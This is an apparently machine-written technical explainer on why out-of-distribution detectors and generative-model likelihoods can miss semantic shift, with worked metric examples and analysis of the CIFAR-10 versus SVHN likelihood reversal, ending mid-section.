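# Why out-of-distribution detectors can miss changes in meaning, and how to test for it

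## What does an out-of-distribution detector measure, and when does it track meaning?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector warns when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model learned from. Engineers add one to a classifier because an ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer. A network with ten classes returns one of ten labels for any image of the right size, even if the image shows something outside all ten. After a warning, the system can fall back on a cautious default or pass the case to a person, which matters most in uses such as medical screening and driving. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution. Two sources of images can differ in what the images show, in how they look, or in both, so researchers have to specify in each study which differences count.

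Much of the current research descends from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave the digit it rated most likely an average probability of 91%. Taken alone, that figure is badly misleading, but real digits tended to get even higher probabilities. The top probability therefore separated digits from noise fairly well, because a detector only needs the two groups to differ.

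Three image collections recur in this research. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). SVHN consists of digits from house numbers in Google Street View, and its cropped version has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images (Hugging Face, *Street View House Numbers*). ImageNet-1K has over a million photographs from Flickr and other search engines, covering 1,000 object categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

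### Scores, thresholds and grades

A detector gives each input a single number, the OOD score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. In this report, a higher score means a more unusual input, though many papers use the opposite sign. Developers usually set the threshold from ID data alone, for instance so that 95% of ID inputs score below it, because they don't know what unfamiliar inputs will turn up.

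The most common measure of a detector's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more unusual score than a random ID input. Suppose a detector gives three ID images the scores 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD images the scores 3, 5 and 6, where higher means more unusual. The OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible ID-OOD pairs, all except 4 and 3, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

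An AUROC below 50% means that the detector ranks the two groups the wrong way round. If the groups in the example swapped scores, the detector would rank only one pair in nine correctly, an AUROC of 11%. Reversing the sign of the detector's scores would restore the 89%, but an engineer would have to know beforehand that the reversal was needed. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) tested a detector that reads an extra confidence output in the classifier, using noise in which every pixel takes one of two extreme values at random. The AUROC was 98% when the classifier had learned ImageNet's objects and 10% when it had learned the scenes of another collection, Places365, so no single choice of sign works for both.

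A second metric, the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95), is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Most of this literature treats ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector misses. In the example, the threshold must be above 4 for all three ID images to pass, and one in three OOD images also scores below it.

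Average precision treats the OOD inputs as the positives and follows what a human reviewer would experience when working down the list from the most unusual input. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs flagged so far. Average precision adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall:

average precision = Σₖ precisionₖ × (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁)

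In the example, the order is OOD, OOD, ID, OOD, ID, ID. Precision is 1, 1 and ¾ at the three points where recall rises, so average precision is 92%. If each ID image occurs ten times, the AUROC stays at 89%, but ten ID images now rank ahead of the last OOD image. Precision there drops to 3/13, and average precision falls to 74%. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, prefer average precision because an AUROC can look good when anomalies are rare, even if most alarms are false.

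### What the common scores compute

Given an input x, a classifier's last hidden layer outputs a list of numbers z, called features. From z, the classifier computes one number fᵢ, called a logit, for each class i. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one: pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with a minus sign so that higher means more unusual:

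MSP score = −maxᵢ pᵢ

The intuition is that an unfamiliar input should leave the classifier torn between labels. With many similar classes, however, familiar inputs do that too. Imagine a three-class network that gives a familiar dog the logits 10 and 10 for two breeds and 0 for "car", and gives a strange object the logits 5, 0 and 0. The top probability is 50% for the dog and 99% for the strange object, so MSP ranks the dog as the more unusual of the two. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed the maximum logit:

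maximum-logit score = −maxᵢ fᵢ

This score depends only on how strong the evidence is for the top class, not on the evidence for its rivals, so the dog (10) now looks more familiar than the object (5). Switching to it raised average AUROC only from 90.1% to 90.2% on the small CIFAR-10 benchmark, but from 76% to 86% on Places365, which has hundreds of overlapping scene types.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, pool the evidence over all classes:

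energy = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Negative energy is a smooth approximation of the maximum logit, so energy is low when at least one logit is large. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the top probability, which MSP uses as its score, equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two signals partly cancel and MSP loses some of the information in them. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gives top probabilities of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to an SVHN image, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

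That example covers only one pair of images. Across six OOD datasets, the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised the average AUROC by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. On SVHN, FPR95 improved while AUROC got slightly worse, so whether one detector beats another can depend on the metric.

Feature-based detectors skip the logits and measure how far z lies from the features of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

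Mahalanobis score = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the average feature vector of class i, and Σ is a covariance matrix, common to all classes, that records how training features spread around those averages. The score is a distance to the closest class centre in which a step counts for more in directions where training features vary little. It suits features that form a bell-shaped cloud around each centre. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for that shape, which the features failed, and proposed a score without the assumption:

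nearest-neighbour score = ‖z′ − z′₍ₖ₎‖

In this formula, z′ is the feature vector rescaled to length one, and z′₍ₖ₎ is its k-th closest neighbour among the training features, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. An input is unusual if its k-th closest training example is far away.

Neither distance is better on every dataset. With the same CIFAR-10 classifier and a threshold that passed 95% of ID images, the Mahalanobis score let through 9% of SVHN images and the nearest-neighbour score 28%. On cropped images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, they let through 68% and 19% respectively. Rescaling discards the length of z, which the maximum logit and energy depend on. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) observed in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors. The choice of layer also matters, and Lee and colleagues often got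 better detection from early layers than from the final features.

Likelihood-based detectors need no classifier. They use a generative model, which learns a probability density p(x) over whole images:

likelihood score = −log p(x)

A model's density must total one over all possible images, so a model that places much of it on images like its training data should have little left for the rest. However, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that some models give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. The density at a single point can exceed one because it is not a probability. If pixel values are whole numbers, a continuous model could raise the density at those values without limit, so researchers first add a little random noise to the pixels, as *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) explains.

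Papers often convert the likelihood into bits per dimension, as van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, do:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / d

where d is the number of values in the image, 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The result is roughly the number of bits per colour value that a compression program built on the model would need. A raw file uses eight. For images of one size, bits per dimension and the likelihood score rank inputs identically.

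None of these formulas has a term for what an image shows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that classifier-based scores measure something other than whether an image comes from another distribution. Logits reflect uncertainty about which known label to assign, and feature distances reflect how atypical the network's internal representation is. The paper concludes that no adjustment of the formulas can remove this mismatch. A score can still track meaning when new content happens to make the classifier unsure or produce features far from the old ones. Whether that happens has to be measured for each detector and each kind of content.

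### The task decides which changes are semantic

To measure whether a detector tracks meaning, we need to distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. A semantic shift is a change in content that matters to the task, usually the arrival of a class absent from training. A covariate shift is a change in appearance, such as blur, drawing style or wording, that leaves the correct label the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines both in terms of inputs x and labels y. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the labelling rule P(y given x) stays fixed. Under semantic shift, the test and training labels don't overlap. Recent work such as *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction.

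Wang and colleagues define semantic shift more strictly, as a change in the labelling rule while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Taken literally, this definition excludes nearly every real case, because photographs of a new animal also change the distribution of inputs. It works better as an ideal for test design, in which the content of the images changes but their look changes as little as possible.

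Whether a change in an image counts as a change in meaning depends on the task, not only on the pixels. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. For a scene classifier, the picture is an anomaly, because the arrangement of furniture makes a room a kitchen or a bedroom. An object recogniser should still identify the bed, despite the odd surroundings. If the kitchen made the recogniser less confident, the recogniser would be relying on context as a shortcut, which Ahmed and Courville count as a bias.

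How broadly a classifier draws its categories creates a further ambiguity. Yang and colleagues consider a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class, but the classifier may have learned only to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is an unfamiliar-looking member of a known category. "Semantic" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the task and its labels. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether detectors should also flag appearance changes severe enough to make the classifier unreliable.

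### Missing new content and reacting to new appearance

Once the task is fixed, a detector can make two errors that discussions often conflate. It can miss a change in content, or it can flag a change in appearance. Suppose that a classifier has learned cats and dogs from ordinary photographs, that new photographs of cats and dogs score about 2, and that the detector flags scores above 5. A rabbit photographed in the same way as the training images tests for the first error, and a pencil sketch of a cat tests for the second.

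| | The cat sketch passes | The cat sketch raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **The rabbit photograph raises an alarm** | Neither error (rabbit 8, sketch 2) | Alarm at appearance only (rabbit 8, sketch 9) |
| **The rabbit photograph passes** | Missed content only (rabbit 2, sketch 2) | Both errors (rabbit 2, sketch 9) |

Only the top-left detector tracks the kind of meaning that matters for the task. The bottom-right one tracks only appearance, yet it would flag a pencil sketch of a rabbit as quickly as the other two that raise alarms.

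A detector can also miss a change because its threshold is too high. If the rabbit scored 4, it would pass the current threshold, but a threshold of 3 would catch it because its score would still be higher than a cat's. When the rabbit scores 2, like any cat, no threshold can separate them. This second case is semantic insensitivity, in which the score hardly changes when the content changes.

The two errors interact when one test contains both kinds of change. Some benchmarks count altered images of known classes as ID, which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls full-spectrum detection. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an especially hard version, in which every ID image shows a known class with an altered appearance and every OOD image shows a new class in the original ImageNet style. The maximum logit reached an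 AUROC of 61% and energy 59%, against about 80% for the paper's own method. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the altered images of known classes as ID, the maximum logit also accepted 87% of the images of new classes.

A tester can't tell from a low figure of this kind which error produced it. A detector that gave ordinary photographs scores of 2, rabbits 4 and sketches of cats 6 would separate rabbits from ordinary photographs perfectly but get 0% for ranking rabbits above sketches. To tell the errors apart, the tester also has to compare each altered group with unaltered ID images.

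Appearance can also change for known and unknown classes together, as when rain affects every image from a roadside camera. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies this situation and finds that detectors relying on information from the training data drop to an AUROC of about 0.5. Both groups now look unlike the training images, so the detectors' scores no longer separate them, even though their content still differs.

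## Why do generative models give unfamiliar images higher likelihood?

A likelihood-based detector works only if the generative model gives low density to images unlike its training data. Nalisnick and colleagues checked this with Glow, a model of a type called a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers, z = f(x). Training adjusts f so that the lists for training images look like random draws from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The density of an image then has two parts:

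log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first part is the Gaussian density of z. The second, called the volume term, records how much f stretches the space around x.

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 for SVHN house numbers, so the house numbers had the higher likelihood. Over an image's 3,072 colour values, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. The same happened with two grey-scale collections, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Images of a single shade had the highest likelihood.

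| Average bits per dimension (lower means more likely) | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.39 | 2.90 |
| Test images from the same collection | 3.46 | 2.96 |
| Digits from another collection (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.39 | 1.83 |
| A blank image (mid-grey or black) | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Random pixels | 15.77 | 8.69 |

SVHN images as a group had likelihoods at the high end of the range, so a few outliers don't explain these averages. The effect disappeared when the datasets were swapped. Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images, as out-of-distribution detection requires. Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, again gave SVHN a higher likelihood than its training images. Glow trained on ImageNet gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 a slightly higher one.

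Nalisnick and colleagues also found this reversal in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout.

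Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN house numbers had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images even in a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. They built this version because the volume term had seemed to be the cause. Before the change, house numbers had a slightly lower Gaussian density than CIFAR-10 images, as unfamiliar images should, but a much larger volume term.

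### How low pixel variance can raise likelihood

The constant-volume version is simple enough to analyse. Start with a second-order approximation of the log-likelihood around some image x₀:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the slope of the log-likelihood at x₀ and H is its curvature. Now average this expression over SVHN, average it over CIFAR-10, and subtract. The first term is the same in both averages and cancels. If both collections have x₀ as their average image, the slope term averages to zero in each. Only the curvature term remains:

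average for SVHN − average for CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)}

Each Σ is the covariance matrix of one collection. If we ignore correlations between pixels, the trace (Tr) multiplies each pixel's curvature by the difference in that pixel's variance between collections and adds up the results.

The next step is to find the curvature. A constant volume term contributes none, which leaves the Gaussian part, −‖f(x)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. This part curves downwards. For every pixel in colour channel c, the curvature is −α_c²/σ², where α_c depends on the trained weights. Adding up the pixel variances in each channel and inserting the measured values gives:

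−(1/2σ²) [α₁²(49.6 − 61.9) + α₂²(52.7 − 59.2) + α₃²(53.6 − 68.1)]
= (1/2σ²) [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²]

The squared weights can't be negative, so SVHN gets the higher average likelihood whatever the weights are. This fits the findings that averaging five models didn't fix the problem and that the gap persisted during training. The log-likelihood is shaped like a hill. Images clustered near the top are higher on average than images scattered widely around it, whether or not the model was trained on images like the clustered ones.

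The formula also correctly predicts other results. Its sign flips when the training and test collections are swapped, which matches the one-way pattern. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour collections, and a model trained on it gave the others a higher likelihood than ImageNet. When Nalisnick and colleagues lowered the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving their pixels towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both rose.

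The derivation depends on several assumptions. The approximation is accurate only near x₀, but real images lie far apart. The two average images are similar but differ by up to 38 on the 256-level pixel scale. The calculation also ignores correlations between pixels and any curvature in f itself. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, object that it assumes the Gaussian part and the volume term behave alike across collections, when in practice both differ considerably. But the second-order formula is exact for a Gaussian that treats pixels as independent, so the failure doesn't require a neural network.

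Nalisnick and colleagues sum up the result by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. That is true of the average and spread of individual pixels, which vary over a narrower range in SVHN's house numbers than in CIFAR-10's photographs, but not of whole images. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) reports that a linear rule can separate FashionMNIST from MNIST and that CIFAR-10 and SVHN are trivially separable.

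### Simple images and compressed size

Variance describes how each pixel varies from image to image, but it leaves out how pixels within an image relate to each other, which greatly affects the likelihood. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used one Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to compare the likelihoods of many image collections. Blank images were the most likely, followed by grey-scale characters, digits and clothes on black backgrounds. Traffic signs and random noise were near or at the bottom. The likelihood seemed to rise as images became simpler.

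To test whether simpler images get higher likelihoods, Serrà and colleagues simplified images of random noise in steps. They divided each image into square blocks and replaced every block with its average colour, using blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. One-pixel blocks leave the noise unchanged, and 32-pixel blocks turn the whole image into one flat colour. The likelihood rose with each increase in block size. None of the images showed an object, so content can't explain the rise.

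Averaging also reduces variance, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of complexity. The average of k² independent pixel values has 1/k² of their variance, which makes larger blocks both simpler and greyer. The formula of Nalisnick and colleagues would predict the same rise in likelihood.

Images on black backgrounds distinguish between the two explanations. A black pixel is further from CIFAR-10's roughly mid-grey average than most CIFAR-10 pixels are, so pixel spread alone would predict a low likelihood for MNIST. Instead, MNIST digits almost always had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 0.1%), which fits the simplicity explanation because black backgrounds are very easy to describe.

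Serrà and colleagues measured an image's complexity as its file size after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. Across the collections, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST. This held for PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF compression. At a correlation of −0.9, compressed size accounts for about 81% of the variation in log-likelihood. According to their analysis, the PNG file size with its sign reversed could replace the trained model's likelihood and detect unfamiliar images about as accurately, even though PNG is not trained on CIFAR-10.

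The correlation also makes the model's successes look less impressive. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 100% for random noise, the most complex input possible, but only 8% for SVHN and between 58% and 66% for five collections of more complicated photographs, including faces and traffic signs. A test that used only noise would have made the detector look perfect. Serrà and colleagues then corrected the score by subtracting the image's compressed size.

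### Flows learn to predict pixels from their neighbours

These experiments show that simple images get high likelihood, but not how a network comes to work that way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside flows to find out. Many flows, including Glow and one called RealNVP, consist of coupling layers. Each layer keeps part of the image fixed and uses it to transform the rest:

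new value = (old value + t) × exp(s)

A small network computes the shift t and the scale s from the fixed part. The volume term is the sum of all the s values, so training rewards a large s. But a large s also magnifies the new value, and the Gaussian part penalises large values. The network can satisfy both terms by making −t an accurate guess of the old value, which leaves little to magnify.

If the guess is off by 0.1, the scale factor exp(s) can be 10 and the new value is 1. If the guess is off by 0.05, the factor can be 20, which doubles the density contributed by that pixel. Halving the prediction error therefore adds about one bit per pixel to the log-likelihood. By this rough estimate, the gap of 1.08 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is what we would expect if prediction errors were about half as large on SVHN's house-number images.

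Predicting a pixel often requires no knowledge of what the image shows. The standard layers hide alternate pixels in a chessboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and a pixel surrounded by black is probably black. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP flow on images of clothing, and its networks also filled in the hidden pixels of handwritten digits accurately. The digits' outlines were visible in z, which suggests that the flow encodes an image's appearance rather than a description of the object.

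The problem remained when Kirichenko and colleagues hid the whole top or bottom half of the image, including the neighbouring pixels. In a model trained only on clothes, the first layer predicted its half poorly, but later layers predicted theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. The model could not have learned from clothes how to infer the top of a digit from its bottom. Instead, the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

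If these shortcuts cause the failure, blocking them should help. Kirichenko and colleagues forced the information inside each small network through a narrow layer of 10, 50 or 100 numbers. When they trained on clothing, clothes had higher likelihood than digits, reversing the usual order. The likelihood of digits fell as the layer narrowed, while that of clothes stayed the same. When they trained on CelebA portraits, the gap shrank, but house numbers still had slightly higher likelihood than portraits. The shortcuts therefore account for much of the problem, though perhaps not all of it.

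In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues changed the input instead of the flow. They passed the images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained a flow on the resulting 1,792 features. The AUROC rose from 6% with raw pixels to 73% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 6% to almost 100% for CelebA against SVHN. There are more than half as many features as the 3,072 pixel values, so the smaller input is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The likelihood can therefore reflect an image's content when the input already represents that content, but here the representation came from a classifier trained on a thousand labelled categories.

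Flows can also separate the collections using raw pixels when trained to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, and it separated the two cleanly. SVHN, which was not used in this training, still had about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so the flow had learned to reject CelebA rather than unfamiliar content in general.

Coupling layers can't fully explain the failure, because PixelCNN has none and fails in the same way, though it also predicts pixels from other pixels. Osada and colleagues found that simpler images had higher likelihood in all five flow designs they examined, and their experiments suggest that the same explanation applies to a later version of PixelCNN.

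### Would a perfect model fail too?

Researchers still dispute whether the high likelihood of house numbers is an error in the model or a property of the true distribution that a perfect model would reproduce. A toy example shows how even a perfect model could fail as a detector. Suppose a source of pictures sends a blank page 10% of the time and otherwise sends one of 900 drawings, each with probability 0.1%. A perfect model assigns exactly these probabilities. If a second source sends only blank pages, the model rates each of them 100 times as likely as any particular drawing, and the likelihood score has an AUROC of 5%.

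#### Typical sets

In many dimensions, the point with the highest probability density can lie in a region where samples almost never fall. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If we draw that many independent numbers from a standard Gaussian, the density is highest where all of them are zero. But their squares average about 1 and so add up to about 3,072, which puts nearly every draw about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at that distance, but the region around the centre is so small that draws practically never land there.

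Nearly all draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian land in a thin shell called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that house numbers resemble the centre of the Gaussian, which has high density but almost no probability. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers despite giving them a high likelihood. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same distinction between typical and high-density regions.

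If this is right, a detector should flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. The 2019 test takes a batch of M inputs and flags it if

| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

Here H is the average of −log p over the training set, and held-out ID data determine the threshold ε. The test worked on several of the difficult pairs, but its performance on the same pair varied drastically between kinds of model. It also can't detect unfamiliar images that have ordinary likelihoods.

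Osada and colleagues found a problem with a related test, which checks whether z lies on the shell. In flows trained on CIFAR-10, z for SVHN images also lies about 55.4 from the centre, so the test accepts them as typical. This is evidence against checking for the shell in z, but it doesn't refute the 2019 test. The likelihood also includes the volume term, so an image whose z lies on the shell can still have an unusually high likelihood.

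#### Entropy

The typical-set account doesn't say which unfamiliar images will get high likelihood. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an answer based on a standard identity. For images from any source Q and a model P_θ:

average of −log p_θ(x) = KL(Q ‖ P_θ) + H(Q)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model describes Q. The second, the entropy of Q, measures how varied its images are. If Q has low entropy, its images can have a high average likelihood even when the model describes Q badly.

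In the toy example, the original source of drawings and blank pages has an entropy of 9.3 bits. A perfect model has no divergence from it, so the total is 9.3 bits. The source of only blank pages has a divergence of 3.3 bits from the model and no entropy, so its total is 3.3 bits. This lower total means the unfamiliar source gets a higher average log-likelihood, because its pictures don't vary.

This explains the one-way pattern, since house numbers are presumably less varied than photographs of animals and vehicles. If the average gap is also large compared with the spread of the log-likelihoods, nearly every house number will have a higher likelihood than nearly every photograph. However, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, because entropy is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so SVHN's lower entropy remains a plausible assumption.

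Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, found a similar pattern within a single collection. They estimated densities from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. With MNIST, all the most likely digits were 1s. The digit 1 is no more common than the others, but 1s vary little in how people write them, so their share of the probability is packed into a smaller region, which gives them a higher density. They conclude that even a correct density is hard to interpret.

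They also removed every 1 from the training set, but 1s remained the most likely digits. The model's density estimate must be wrong in this case, because the new training distribution contains no 1s and should give them a density of zero.

#### Model error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) make the same argument about house numbers in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even after infinitely many draws. If house numbers never occur there, their true density is zero, and a model that assigns them a higher density is wrong. A perfect model would therefore always separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

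For the typical-set account to hold, house numbers must instead have some chance of appearing in CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues show that no detector could then be perfect, since some house numbers would be CIFAR-10 images. In the toy example, one familiar picture in ten is a blank page, and no detector can tell it from an unfamiliar blank page. They also show that a wrong model could detect unfamiliar images better than a perfect one. A model that mistakenly gave blank pages a probability of 0.01% would rank them as more unusual than any drawing and raise the AUROC from 5% to 95%.

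Zhang and colleagues also prove that, whatever the cause of the failure, any single score will be unable to detect some changes. For example, suppose a new source sends the blank page 10% of the time and the same drawing the other 90%. Its likelihoods have exactly the same distribution as the original source's, so the likelihood detector can do no better than chance.

A model can make such a large error and still produce good images because likelihood here is a density, which is probability divided by volume. A model could give all images that resemble house numbers a combined probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so nobody would ever see it generate one. If those images occupy a small enough region, their density is still enormous. Taking so little probability from elsewhere has practically no effect on the likelihood of the training images.

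Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any model with a bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, a second model exists that gives every training image the same density and the unfamiliar images an arbitrarily high density. Both models score equally on the training objective, so the network's design must determine the density away from the training data.

A much simpler model shows how a model's design can force this kind of error. Suppose the data form two tight clusters at −1 and 1, and the model is a single bell curve. The best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the density peaks at 0, where there are no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a similar example and argues that image models are likely to have the same mismatch.

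For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, model error is the most convincing explanation of why house numbers have a high density at all. The two datasets are easy to separate, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that a perfect model would give a non-overlapping source an infinite divergence, which no experiment shows. But entropy and local predictability are needed to predict which images will gain likelihood, because they explain why blank images and house numbers gain it while noise loses it. The two explanations are therefore more compatible than they first appear, though the question isn't settled, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still describes model error and the dominance of low-level features as separate explanations.

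### Newer image models and tables of data

Most of this evidence comes from models that are no longer the best image generators. Many current systems use rectified flow, which trains a network to turn random noise into an image along nearly straight paths. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) computed likelihoods for such a model on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. The images with the highest likelihood were visibly simple, and those with the lowest were complex. Rao and Moyer cite earlier work by Goodier and Campbell that found the same bias in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

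Rao and Moyer show this with example images from one collection rather than an AUROC between two. Their result establishes that the preference for simple images persists, but not that rectified flows rank SVHN above CIFAR-10. They also measure the model's error in reconstructing an image from noisy versions of it, which they use to tell training images from held-out ones. Dividing this error by the image's JPEG file size raised the AUROC for this task from 75% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 93% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Correcting for file size would be unlikely to help this much if image complexity had little influence on the error.

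The problem is rare in tables of data, such as medical measurements or financial records. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a simple flow on all 47 tables in the ADBench benchmark. Its AUROC fell below 50% on only one, a table of yeast data, where it was 47%. Eight of the 13 other detectors also fell below 50% on that table, which suggests that the table itself is difficult. The flow's average AUROC across the benchmark was 86%, the highest of all the methods.

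Kim and colleagues also define the failure formally, and none of the 47 tables meets their definition. It requires most other detectors to beat the flow, and the smallest of their winning margins to exceed a set value. This is a demanding standard, because a single detector that wins narrowly rules out a failure. But the conclusion doesn't depend on how strict the definition is. The largest margin by which any detector beat the flow on any table was 17 percentage points, whereas good classifier-based detectors beat Glow by more than 80 points on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

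One explanation is that columns in a table are harder to predict from each other than neighbouring pixels are. Kim and colleagues estimated how many independent directions of variation each dataset has. The estimate was 11 for CIFAR-10, or 0.4% of its 3,072 dimensions, and between 39% and 81% of the number of columns for four of the tables. A flow trained on a table therefore has fewer opportunities to gain likelihood through the local prediction that Kirichenko and colleagues found in images.

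The other explanation is the number of dimensions, which is below 100 for most of the tables. Suppose each independent feature gives the unfamiliar data an advantage in log-likelihood equal to a tenth of the random variation in that feature's contribution. The total advantage grows in proportion to the number of features, but the total random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The AUROC would be about 38% with 10 features and practically zero with 3,072.

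To test this, Kim and colleagues converted images into roughly independent components and trained flows on different numbers of them. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 8% with 1,024 components and 35% with 30. With the datasets swapped, where detection works, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 99% to 86%. Using fewer components weakened the effect in both directions, but SVHN's house numbers still tended to have the higher likelihood with 30 components. Anomalies in a small table could presumably also have higher likelihood than its normal rows if they varied less.

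## Do corrected likelihood scores respond to content?

A correction can raise the AUROC of a likelihood score by making the score depend on what an image shows, or merely by offsetting the higher likelihood of simple images. Testing on CIFAR-10 against SVHN can't distinguish between these explanations, because SVHN's house numbers differ from CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles in both content and complexity.

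CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, is a better test. Serrà and colleagues found that PNG file size alone gave an AUROC of 8% for SVHN against CIFAR-10, but 48%, close to chance, for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. A correction for complexity alone should therefore do little for this pair. Some kinds of animal and vehicle appear in both datasets, so perfect separation isn't realistic. But Serrà and colleagues cite a classifier-based detector that reached 93% using labels and extra outlier images, so the difference in content is large enough to detect.

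### Ratios to a background model

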